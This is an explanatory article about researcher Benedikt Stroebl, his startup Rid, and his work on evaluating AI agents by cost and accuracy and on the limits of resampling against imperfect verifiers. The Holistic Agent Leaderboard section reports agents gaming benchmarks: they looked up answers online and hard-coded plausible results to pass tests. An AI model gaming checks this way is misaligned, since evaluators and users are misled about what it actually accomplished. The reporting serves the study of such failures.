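# Benedikt Stroebl's career and research on evaluating AI agents

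## Who is Benedikt Stroebl, and is he still at Princeton?

Benedikt Stroebl, also spelled Ströbl, is a researcher who works on evaluating AI agents, which are systems in which a language model takes a series of actions, such as running code or browsing the web, to complete a task. He did most of this work as a PhD student at Princeton University, with his adviser Arvind Narayanan and fellow student Sayash Kapoor. In 2025 he co-founded Rid, a startup that used AI agents to sell people's second-hand goods.

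His reputation rests mainly on two arguments. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argued that researchers should judge agents on cost as well as accuracy. A few months later, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that having a model keep trying until an answer passes an imperfect check can improve accuracy only so far, because some wrong answers pass too. He was also second of 31 authors on *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which described a public ranking of agents. The website of Princeton University's research group on the subject, *SAgE* (Science of Agent Evaluation), lists four papers accepted by journals or conferences among its key projects, and Stroebl is an author of all four.

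### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

A plain language model answers a prompt with text, while an agent can open a browser or type commands into a computer, read the result, and choose its next step, sometimes over hundreds of steps. The word "agent" is older than language models, and in traditional AI it means anything that perceives and acts on its environment, which Kapoor and colleagues noted would include a thermostat.

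They treated "agentic" as a matter of degree instead of proposing a new definition, and collected the factors that make researchers call one system more agentic than another. Some factors concern the setting. An agent may face many kinds of task, several parties with different interests, long time spans and unexpected changes, and it may have to work out for itself how to reach a goal. Others concern the user, who can give instructions in ordinary language and leave the system to act with little supervision. The rest concern design. A system is more agentic if it uses tools such as web search, makes plans, or lets the language model, rather than a fixed program, decide what happens next.

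A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent, including the prompts, tools and control logic around the model. SWE-Agent, a scaffold for repairing software, gives the model a special command line for editing code. BrowserUse and SeeAct are scaffolds for work on websites. BrowserUse automates a browser, while SeeAct has the model work from screenshots. When Kapoor and colleagues ran both web scaffolds on the same tasks, Anthropic's Claude models did better with BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, so models that ran in different scaffolds are hard to compare. Such mismatches were common. Only two of the nine benchmarks in the 2025 paper had earlier results in which four or more of the paper's models shared a scaffold.

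A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. HumanEval, which appears in both 2024 papers above, has 164 short programming problems, and a program counts as correct if it passes the tests for its problem. CORE-Bench, which Stroebl helped create, is closer to real work. Its 270 tasks, drawn from 90 scientific papers in computer science, social science and medicine, require an agent to reproduce a paper's computational results.

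A rollout, which is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments by which companies bill for the use of a model. The developers of SWE-Agent, for instance, capped the cost of each run at $4. An agent can also get stuck in a loop or do something harmful during a rollout, which a score for the final answer will not show. For these reasons, Stroebl and his co-authors treated agent evaluation as a separate subject from language model testing, with different problems.

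### Education and early work

Stroebl earned a bachelor's degree in management and computer engineering at the Technical University of Munich, then a master's degree in data science for public policy at the Hertie School in Berlin. The fullest account of his other experience is *Benedikt Ströbl*, an undated Princeton University profile from his second year as a doctoral student. It lists several research assistant posts and a summer at the Oxford Internet Institute, where he studied the threat of misinformation on social media. He also worked at Google and for the head of digital policy in a former German federal government. The profile gives no dates for these jobs.

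Most of this experience involved online platforms, and so did the research he first planned at Princeton, which did not include AI agents. He wanted to understand "the interconnection of the platform economy with our information ecosystem".

Stroebl's interests had changed by the time he wrote his homepage, *Benedikt Stroebl*, which lists rigorous ways of evaluating AI agents, with an emphasis on their real-world usefulness. The homepage is also undated, but his papers help date the change. *AI Agents That Matter* came out on July 2, 2024, and he and his coauthors were already checking which published coding agents had public code in late April of that year, so he had probably turned to agents by that spring.

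He continued to do some policy work, and the homepage mentions efforts to close the gap between AI research and policy-making to improve public-sector decisions. His list of co-authors also grew. His entry, *Stroebl, Benedikt*, in ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, includes 2025 papers on the safety of agents that retrieve information, agents for offensive hacking, and getting more varied output from language models.

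### The PhD and the Center for Information Technology Policy

Princeton lists Stroebl in its policy school, though his adviser is a computer scientist and he has published several papers at machine learning conferences. The second-year profile places him in the Science, Technology and Environmental Policy cluster of the School of Public and International Affairs. A second page with the same title, Princeton University's *Benedikt Ströbl*, is his entry in the directory of the Center for Information Technology Policy. That page, also undated, describes him as a PhD student in the same school. On his homepage, Stroebl names the Center but not the school, and he lists Narayanan as his adviser.

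These descriptions are compatible. Princeton University's *Center for Information Technology Policy* describes the Center as a joint initiative of the engineering school and the policy school, where engineers, policy scholars and social scientists study how digital technologies interact with policy, markets and society. A policy student working under a computer scientist fits that purpose.

Narayanan is a professor of computer science and directs the Center. Much of his earlier research was about privacy. According to Princeton University's *Bio*, he led a project that uncovered how companies collect and use personal information, and his work was among the first to show that machine learning reflects cultural stereotypes. He has co-written textbooks on Bitcoin and on fairness in machine learning.

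Kapoor is Stroebl's most frequent co-author among the students. The two shared first authorship of *AI Agents That Matter*. Stroebl was first author of the resampling paper, and Kapoor and Narayanan were his only co-authors. Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), a book on how to tell what AI can do from what it cannot, and the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their newsletter, which has the same title as the essay, has more than 90,000 readers.

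Kapoor has since completed his PhD in computer science and is an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley's School of Information, according to Princeton University's *Bio*, a page that mentions honours from 2026. He is also a founder of STABL, a non-profit that studies how society adapts to advanced AI.

### Rid and the companies that followed

Stroebl went into business with Veniamin Veselovsky, whom he had met while both were PhD students at Princeton working on language models. The two had already done research together, and Narayanan's publication list at Princeton University includes a 2025 manuscript by them and others on cultural knowledge in language models.

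Their company, Rid, joined the Summer 2025 batch of Y Combinator, an accelerator that gives young startups money and advice in exchange for a stake. Rid launched on August 11, 2025, according to *Rid* (2025), its listing on Product Hunt, a website for new products. Its slogan was "Sell with a text", and its founders promised to make selling easier than buying.

According to Y Combinator's *Rid*, an undated company profile that includes the launch announcement, a customer texted the service a photo of an unwanted item. Rid's agents then researched the product, listed it on marketplaces they picked, answered buyers' questions and negotiated with them. The next message the customer received was about collecting the item. At launch, Rid operated only in the San Francisco Bay Area, and its two founders were the whole team.

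This product was strongly agentic by the criteria Stroebl had helped collect a year earlier. The customer gave one short instruction in ordinary language and left the software to deal with strangers who had their own interests. A bad bargain or a missed pickup would also have left a real person worse off, unlike a failed benchmark task.

The company later moved from resale to forecasting. Its page in Y Combinator's directory, which used to profile Rid, now describes Chestnut Forty, an "AI forecasting company for global macro events" with the same founding year and batch. Y Combinator's *Chestnut Forty* is undated, but it uses the new name, so it is later than Rid's profile. It lists a team of one and a single founder, Veselovsky. If that is accurate, Stroebl was by then neither a listed founder nor an employee.

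A third name, Preseen, appeared in 2026. Aditya Agarwal, whose firm South Park Commons led Preseen's first major funding round, announced the investment on July 30. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026) describes Preseen as a two-founder company run by Veselovsky and Theo Summer, and does not mention Stroebl, Rid or Chestnut Forty. The link between Chestnut Forty and Preseen is a fairly safe inference, because Veselovsky is a founder of both and both make forecasts about "global macro events".

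Preseen's customers ask a question with a deadline, such as one about an election, and receive a probability about fifteen minutes later, which the system keeps updating as events unfold. Several agents work independently, using primary records, so that they do not all make the same mistake, and the system combines their estimates. Agarwal reports that Preseen's bot finished first of 164 in a forecasting tournament in autumn 2025, and third of 1,283 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. Agarwal is an investor in Preseen, but the contests are public and scored by other people.

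By his account, Preseen had been learning from the outcomes of its forecasts since the autumn of 2025, so at least one of its founders was working on forecasting within months of Rid's launch. Summer had built his own forecasting tool that year and won a tournament with it before he quit his software job. Neither Agarwal nor Y Combinator says when or why Stroebl and Veselovsky stopped working together.

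### His present position

It is unclear whether Stroebl is still at Princeton. The available evidence conflicts, and no announcement of a completed degree, a leave of absence or a new job had surfaced by December 2026.

Princeton's two profiles and his homepage all list him as a PhD student, but any of them could be years old. The policy school profile still lists him as a second-year student. The homepage doesn't mention Rid, which suggests he last revised it before the summer of 2025, although he may have left the company out.

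The evidence that he left is no stronger. Y Combinator's profile of Rid calls Veselovsky a "drop out" but not Stroebl, who may have kept his place at Princeton while he tried out the company. *Benedikt Stroebl*, a profile on the third-party directory Startup Intros, does describe his doctoral studies in the past tense and lists him as Rid's chief technology officer. It seems to date from mid-2025, since it describes the startup as "currently participating" in the Summer 2025 batch. Such directories are weak evidence about enrolment, and this one is also out of date about the company.

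His recent papers don't establish whether he is still at Princeton. Both the resampling paper and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. But the resampling paper dates from November 2024, well before Rid existed, and the Princeton address on it may show only where he did the work. The leaderboard paper came out in October 2025, two months after Rid's launch, and uses model prices from September 24 of that year, so the team was still working on it after the startup launched. It has 31 authors, though, so this shows little about how Stroebl himself was spending his time.

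Stroebl was a Princeton PhD student when he did the research he is known for, but it is unclear whether he still is one in late 2026. He was a co-founder of Rid in 2025, but the company has since changed its name and its business, apparently without him.

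## Why does he want agents judged on cost as well as accuracy?

Stroebl's argument starts from the fact that developers can raise an agent's accuracy by spending more money. A language model gives varying answers to the same question, so a system that asks many times and keeps an answer that passes some check will usually outscore one that asks once. AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests, solved almost nothing on its first try, but over 15% of problems with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. Someone who sees only the final score can't tell whether a system is better designed or its developers just spent more on running it.

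Stroebl first made the case in April 2024 in *AI leaderboards are no longer useful*, a blog post written with Kapoor and Narayanan. They noted that the most accurate public system for writing code was LDB, an agent that calls a language model repeatedly. They asked whether a 2% improvement is better if it costs 100 times as much, and proposed replacing rankings with Pareto curves.

### The Pareto frontier

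A Pareto curve plots accuracy against cost. Suppose agent A solves 70% of a benchmark's tasks for $2, agent B solves 80% for $20, and agent C solves 75% for $30. A ranking by accuracy puts C second, but B is cheaper and more accurate, so nobody has a reason to choose C. A and B form the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. The choice between A and B depends on whether ten more percentage points of accuracy are worth $18 to the buyer.

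If C's price fell to $15, neither rival would beat it on both cost and accuracy, because A is less accurate and B costs more. But a user who sent a random half of the tasks to A and the rest to B would on average solve 75% of them for $11. Kapoor and colleagues allow such mixtures when they draw the frontier in *AI Agents That Matter*, so C would still be off it.

### Simple strategies against elaborate agents

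The paper, which appeared in a journal in May 2025, includes the main experiment from the blog post. The experiment used the HumanEval programming problems, on which several elaborate agents were then competing for the top score. Kapoor and colleagues re-ran three agents whose code was public. All three test the model's first program on examples that come with the problem. If the program fails, LDB debugs it, LATS explores other ways of writing it, and Reflexion has the model reflect on what went wrong before trying again.

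The team compared these agents with three much simpler strategies that used the same example tests:

- **Retry** asks the same model again, up to five times, until a program passes.
- **Warming** does the same but gradually raises the temperature, a setting that makes the answers more varied.
- **Escalation** starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones, ending with GPT-4, each time a program fails.

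The team ran each system five times and found no significant difference in accuracy between warming and the best elaborate agent. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Escalation was more accurate than a version of LDB that used GPT-3.5 and cost less than half as much. The team's *Appendix for the article AI leaderboards are no longer useful* reports the same pattern with older versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

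Many researchers had credited planning, reflection and debugging for agents' high scores on HumanEval. But Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper proposing such an agent that had compared it with any of the three strategies based on repeated attempts, so the gains might have come from repetition alone. They therefore want even researchers who don't care about money to control for cost.

The result is now mainly of historical interest because all the models in it are obsolete. HumanEval also suits retrying unusually well because its problems come with tests. Stroebl later showed that there is a limit to how much retrying can help when the tests are imperfect. The paper acknowledged that elaborate methods might help on harder tasks. It noted that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, beat the older GPT-4o with retries and reflection, even after accounting for the computation each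 used.

Measuring cost also lets developers reduce it. The team showed this on HotPotQA, a set of questions whose answers require several Wikipedia articles, using DSPy, a framework that improves an agent's prompts automatically. DSPy raised accuracy by adding up to eight worked examples to every prompt, which made each call more expensive. The team modified DSPy to search for settings that kept accuracy high with fewer tokens. This cut the running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and by 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The search itself costs money, but the savings covered that after about 1,350 questions. The test used only 200 questions and scored whether the agent found the right articles, not whether it answered correctly, and the team presented it as only a starting point.

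### What happens when prices fall

One objection is that prices change too fast for a dollar figure to mean much. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 in September 2025, while the team's leaderboard lists its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, at $5.

Kapoor and colleagues anticipated this objection. They distinguished researchers, who want to know whether a new method works, from developers, who are choosing a system to build into a product. They agreed that researchers should usually avoid dollar costs and control for something more stable, such as the computation used in training. Developers, though, need to measure the price itself, and a fall in price is useful for them to know about. To keep cost figures from becoming outdated, they suggested publishing token counts too, so that anyone can recalculate the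 cost at current prices. The leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard* lets readers do this, although its costs ignore the savings from caching, which lets a company charge less for text that a model has already processed.

They also argued that substitutes for price can mislead. The French company Mistral had advertised a model with a chart that used active parameters, the parameters used to process each token, as a stand-in for cost. On that chart, Mixtral 8x7B seemed to cost about as much as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but one provider was charging twice as much for Mixtral.

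A benchmark can also distort costs. NovelQA, which tests models on questions about novels, gives a model the whole book once and asks all the questions together. On that test, a system that looks up only the relevant passages costs half as much as one that reads the whole book. But readers usually ask one question at a time, and looking up passages then costs less than a twentieth as much, with roughly equal accuracy.

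Recalculating prices updates the cost of old runs, but it can't show how a newer model would have performed.

### Shortcuts and missing held-out tests

Accuracy can also mislead when an agent's design fits the test too closely. Machine learning researchers guard against this with held-out tests, which developers don't see while building a system. Kapoor and colleagues argued that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more its held-out test should differ from the tasks its developers saw. A general web-browsing agent, for example, should be tested on entirely new kinds of web tasks. Of the 33 agent benchmarks they examined, only eight had a suitable held-out test or plans for one. Seventeen had no held-out test and no sign that one was planned.

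Their main example was WebArena, which has 812 tasks on copies of sites such as Reddit and GitLab. The top agent, STeP, scored 35.8%, over ten points ahead of the next best. Its developers had written fixed procedures for particular tasks. For instance, to find a user's profile on the Reddit copy, STeP added a fixed ending to the web address, which would fail if the site changed its addresses. The paper did not accuse STeP's developers of cheating, since they had set out to build procedures for known tasks. It held benchmark designers responsible, because designing a test without shortcuts is easier than inspecting every agent.

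### CORE-Bench

Stroebl and his colleagues tried to build a more realistic test, *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), in which agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers. Each paper has one task at each of three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the agent receives the output of the paper's code and only has to find the right results in it. At the hardest, it receives the code and a file of instructions, and must install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. An agent passes only if it answers every question correctly.

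The best early agent, CORE-Agent, solved 60% of the easiest tasks but only 21% of the hardest. The team built it by adapting the general-purpose agent AutoGPT to the benchmark, and ran it on GPT-4o. Unadapted AutoGPT solved 6.7% of the hardest tasks with the same model, so a few days' work on the scaffold roughly tripled the score.

A different scaffold later overturned the team's own results. On December 3, 2025, Kapoor announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the researcher Nicholas Carlini had run the hardest tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% with Claude Code, compared with 42% with CORE-Agent. The team then checked the remaining failures by hand, corrected the grading of eight tasks, and dropped a ninth whose dataset was no longer online, which brought the score to 95%. Some of the eight had vague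 instructions, and in others the automatic grader had rejected tiny rounding differences. Such errors had hardly mattered when the best agents scored about 20%, because few got far enough to run into them.

The new scaffold did not help every model. Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code. Kapoor was unsure why, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions held stronger models back. The record-setting run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, was also cheaper, at $87 for the whole test. The previous best, Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, had cost $412 and scored 51%.

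"Solved" applies to the benchmark, not to scientific reproduction in general. All its papers came from CodeOcean, a site for sharing runnable code, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticised this as a bias towards papers that were already reproducible. Siegel and colleagues chose the site because checking about a hundred ordinary papers by hand would have been impractical. They also excluded code that took more than 45 minutes to run. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, which Stroebl did not co-author, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a solved benchmark can still measure other things, such as efficiency and reliability.

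### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The 2024 paper had also found that published scores were hard to compare. Three of HumanEval's problems lack example tests, and some teams removed those problems while another wrote new tests for them. Running the agent SWE-Agent once on the full SWE-bench, a set of over 2,000 software repairs, could also cost over $8,000, so few teams repeated their runs to measure how much the scores varied.

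The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) was an attempt to fix this with a shared harness, the software that runs a test. It accepts any agent that fits a simple interface, runs it on hundreds of virtual machines at once, and records every model call and its cost. Kapoor and colleagues used the harness for 21,730 agent runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. According to a note on the HAL paper, Kapoor and Stroebl contributed equally.

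Expensive agents were often poor value. The most expensive run was on the Pareto frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, an agent that cost $171 was two percentage points more accurate than one that cost $1,577. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when the team measured cost in tokens, but in only one when it measured cost in dollars.

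However, an agent on the frontier isn't necessarily good. One agent that the CORE-Bench page labels "Pareto optimal" solved under 9% of the tasks, for about $2. Few scientists would want to use it, but it qualifies because no cheaper agent did better.

HAL's most surprising result was that raising reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Those 21 include ties, so the abstract's claim that more effort reduced accuracy in most runs is slightly overstated. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because most entries on the CORE-Bench page come from a single run of 45 tasks, where one task changes the score by more than two percentage points.

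Results for newer models are mixed. *Claw-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on 161 general tasks, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 23.6 points higher at high effort than at low effort, while the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 stayed within 3.7 points across three effort settings. On a coding benchmark in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, GPT-6 Astra solved 16.3% of 196 checkpoints at very high effort and 14.8% at medium effort, so it solved three more checkpoints at almost three times the cost.

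Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search the agents' logs for misconduct, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents had found the benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task. On other benchmarks, some wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Agents booking flights sometimes used the wrong credit card. An agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a customer's card number can both score zero on accuracy. The researchers also found in the logs that a scaffold from another team's benchmark included test questions among its examples, so they discarded those results.

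In the paper, the team planned to keep testing new models for two years, but it has paused adding them while it works on measuring reliability, according to the leaderboard's home page, Princeton University's *HAL*. By then it had recorded 26,597 rollouts. The newest models on the CORE-Bench page date from November 2025, so by late 2026 HAL was no longer a guide to which agent to buy.

### How large should the budget be?

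Evaluators often cap how much an agent can spend, and a low cap can hide what a model can do. CORE-Bench stopped agents after they had spent $4 on a task. When Siegel and colleagues raised the limit to $10 on their practice tasks, GPT-4o's score rose from 26% to 31%, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini's score didn't change. GPT-4o's successful attempts cost $0.54 on average and its failures $2.59, because an agent that got stuck rarely recovered.

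Newer models can make better use of a large token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with far more tokens than usual. How much the extra tokens helped depended heavily on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
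|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while newer ones generally kept gaining, so a low cap could also hide progress from one generation to the next. The scoring was generous, though, because a model could submit up to 999 answers and needed only one to be correct. In half of the runs, the model also learned whether each answer was right, which is feedback real users often can't give. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

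A tight budget doesn't explain every failure either. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents given 5 million tokens could turn their abilities into cheap, reusable tools. Removing the limit improved some results, but 39 of the 60 original runs had ended because the agent declared the task complete. One agent stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, after answering 49 questions out of millions.

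These findings count against low caps more than against measuring cost. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report how performance changes with the computation a model uses, which is close to the curve that Stroebl and his co-authors proposed in 2024. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who include former collaborators of Stroebl, also concede in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can understate what agents can do, partly because evaluators run them cheaply. Stroebl is not an author of that paper, but two of the institute's researchers, Harry Coppock and Cozmin Ududec, co-wrote both it and the study of budgets.

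Kapoor and colleagues recommend a few long, expensive trials alongside benchmarks, to give early warning of what agents may soon do routinely. They still ask evaluators to report costs and, where feasible, the success rate per dollar. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000. Developing the app cost $25, and almost all the rest was spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

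## Can a weak model match a strong one by trying again?

Resampling means drawing new answers from the same model until one passes a check, called a verifier. For a program, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and check the outputs. For a mathematical proof, it can be a proof checker, and for many other tasks it is another language model acting as a judge. Resampling is a form of inference scaling, which means using more computation when running a model rather than when training it.

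Earlier research found that the share of tasks a model solves at least once keeps rising with the number of attempts, often as that number grows by several orders of magnitude. This raised hopes that a small, cheap model might match a large one if it tried often enough.

But a user needs one answer, so someone or something has to pick the correct one from the model's attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. With enough attempts, the model found a correct answer to 98% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but picking its most common answer to each problem gave an accuracy of only about 43%.

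A good verifier can narrow the gap between a weak model and a strong one, but Stroebl and colleagues argued that it can't close the gap if it sometimes accepts wrong answers (false positives). They acknowledged that this weakened the case for retrying that they had made in *AI Agents That Matter*.

### The ceiling

Suppose that a model answers a task correctly with probability p on each attempt. The verifier accepts every correct answer, and accepts a wrong one with probability f. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

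- The answer is correct and passes, with probability p.
- The answer is wrong but passes, with probability (1 − p)f.
- The answer is wrong and fails, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f).

After a failure the model tries again with the same chances as before, so failures only cause delay. The accuracy of the answers that pass is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. If f is 0.1, a model with p = 0.3 reaches 0.3 / 0.37, or about 81%. A model with p = 0.1 reaches 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53%, so it can never match a stronger model that scores 60% on its first attempt.

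Most of the benefit comes from the early attempts. By Iyengar's formula, accuracy after a limited number of attempts is exactly the ceiling multiplied by the chance that at least one answer passes. The model with p = 0.1 scores 10% with one attempt, 46% with ten and 52% with twenty.

A stricter verifier raises the limit a great deal. Cutting f from 0.1 to 0.01 lifts the same model's limit from 53% to 92%, and if f is zero, the limit is 100% for any task the model can ever solve. Rejecting correct answers is less serious. If f is zero, the model only needs more attempts, but otherwise the limit falls too. If the verifier in the example rejected half of the correct answers, the limit would fall from 53% to 36%.

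A real benchmark contains tasks of different difficulty, so its ceiling is the average of its tasks' ceilings. Putting the average p into the formula gives the wrong result. For example, if two tasks have p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, and f = 0.1 for both, their ceilings are 99% and 53%, which average 76%, but the formula gives 91% for the average p of 0.5. Test quality also varies between tasks. If a model can never solve a task, any answer it gives that passes the tests is wrong.

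These differences are large in practice. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved Iyengar's mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer to 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

### What the experiments found

Stroebl and his co-authors measured the ceiling directly on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks. They used the benchmarks' ordinary tests as the verifier, then checked whether programs were actually correct with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests. A program that passed the ordinary tests but failed the fuller ones was a false positive. The team dropped tasks with faulty or inconsistent tests, which left 150 from HumanEval and 321 from MBPP.

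The models ranged from small, older ones such as Vicuna 7B and CodeGen to GPT-4o. They also included Meta's Llama 3.1 and Code Llama and Cohere's Command models. The team used at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. It collected 1,000 per HumanEval task from Command Light, a weak model, because so few of that model's programs passed.

The lower a model's accuracy with one attempt (its single-sample accuracy), the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For many weaker models, the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no amount of resampling could bring those models level with GPT-4o.

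Poor tests caused much of the effect. On 70 of the HumanEval tasks and 128 of the MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct, and the link with model strength was stronger on these tasks. One of these tasks was to return the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen's program also cut off their decimals, but it passed because the ordinary tests used only whole numbers.

Some false positives are debatable. One program stopped with an error when given an empty list, but the fuller tests expected an empty list back. Stroebl and his co-authors noted that the tasks often leave such cases unclear. They expected this to affect weak and strong models alike, but did not check.

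The paper uses "false positive rate" for the share of passing answers that are wrong, while f in the formula is the share of wrong answers that pass. The two can move in opposite directions. When Iyengar reanalysed the team's HumanEval programs, f rose with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A likely reason is that a strong model's mistakes are subtle, while many of a weak model's programs fail on any input.

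This means the simple example understates how well weak models can do. With f at 1.5%, a model with p = 0.1 would have a ceiling of 88%, not 53%. The formula alone doesn't prove that a weak model can't match a strong one. The evidence for that comes from direct measurement. Weak models had a lower f, but they wrote so many more wrong programs that a larger share of their passing programs were wrong.

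False positives, which passed only the ordinary tests, were also more poorly written. The team asked models to follow rules on naming, line length and comments, such as keeping every line under 70 characters. For every model and every rule, false positives followed the rule less often than correct programs did. The team guessed that the same would hold for qualities that are harder to measure, such as simplicity.

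### When to stop trying

An extra attempt can't lower a model's score if a wrong answer and no answer both score zero. It can do harm when a wrong answer is worse than none, as when a company releases software with a hidden bug. Stroebl and his co-authors therefore gave one point for a correct program, zero if no program passed, and a penalty for an incorrect program that passed. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tested. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts, even if computation was free.

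This is because tasks tended to be either easy or hard for a given model. Each failure makes it more likely that the task is hard, and a program that passes on a hard task is more likely to be wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, the team counted 58% of HumanEval tasks as easy and the rest as hard. The model wrote a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones, and a quarter of its wrong programs passed. The team's formulas give the following chances for each attempt if all earlier attempts failed.

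| Attempt | Task is hard | Correct program passes | Wrong program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

The third attempt is more likely to produce a wrong program that passes than a correct one. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the user should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and if it does ten times as much, the user shouldn't make any.

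The pattern was weaker for Code Llama and Command. Their risk of a false positive rose slowly with more attempts, so the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty was low. The team could not explain the difference. It also had no evidence about how large the penalty is in any real job, so "fewer than 10" attempts is not a general rule.

### How the paper changed

In the first version of *Inference Scaling FLaws*, released on November 26, 2024, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that there is "no free lunch for inference scaling". The March 2026 version has a narrower title and abstract, which restrict the claim to resampling. It also removes reasoning, self-criticism and the merging of several answers from a table of methods with known limits. The formal argument and the main results are unchanged.

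In the later version, Stroebl and his co-authors also warned that false positives can end up in training data, because developers often train reasoning models on answers that have passed a verifier. They suggested that this would hold back developers who have only weak models and imperfect verifiers, but they ran no training experiments.

Even so, verification seems useful in training. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compared training a model on right-or-wrong feedback with training it to imitate worked solutions. They proved that, under certain conditions, feedback makes better use of extra computation, and their experiments on mathematics problems supported this.

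### Better verifiers

Later researchers have mostly accepted the ceiling and looked for ways to raise it. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026), for example, cites the ceiling as a reason to choose the number of attempts carefully.

Stroebl and his co-authors noted that the ceiling does not apply when the verifier is a proof checker, because a proof checker never accepts an invalid proof. But *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that perfect verifiers are rare outside a few fields.

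In software, a checker can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but someone must first write the specification. If it doesn't say what the user wants, even a flawless checker will approve the wrong program. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested whether language models could write correct specifications for 500 real software problems. On about half of them, success varied from one run to the next.

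The tests in newer benchmarks are imperfect too. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 74.4% to 58.0%, and GPT-4o's fell from 23.2% to 16.8%. If the new tests are right, 22% of the Claude Opus 4.5 repairs that passed the original tests were wrong, compared with 34% for the weaker GPT-5 nano. But the figure was also 22% for gpt-oss-120b, which solved far fewer tasks than either model, so a model's strength seems less closely linked to its rate of false positives here than on HumanEval.

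Few real programming tasks come with tests written by people, and the resampling paper left open what happens when a model writes them. *Verification Trap* (2026) examined tasks whose descriptions contain a false premise, and measured how often a system chose a wrong program when a correct one was available. Increasing the number of model-written tests from 5 to 30 made almost no difference on HumanEval+ and helped only modestly on MBPP. According to the study, the tests themselves are contaminated, so adding more repeats the error.

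A different approach uses the extra computation to find mistakes. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), one step proposes specific errors in an answer, and another takes up to 16 votes on whether each error is real. This can make an existing verifier stricter.

Models can also check their own work with some success. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generate many answers and verify them itself, which raised its reasoning performance above that of OpenAI's o1-preview. This is consistent with the ceiling, which depends on the verifier, but it is a reason not to read Stroebl's paper as a general argument against repeated attempts.

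### Choosing among several answers

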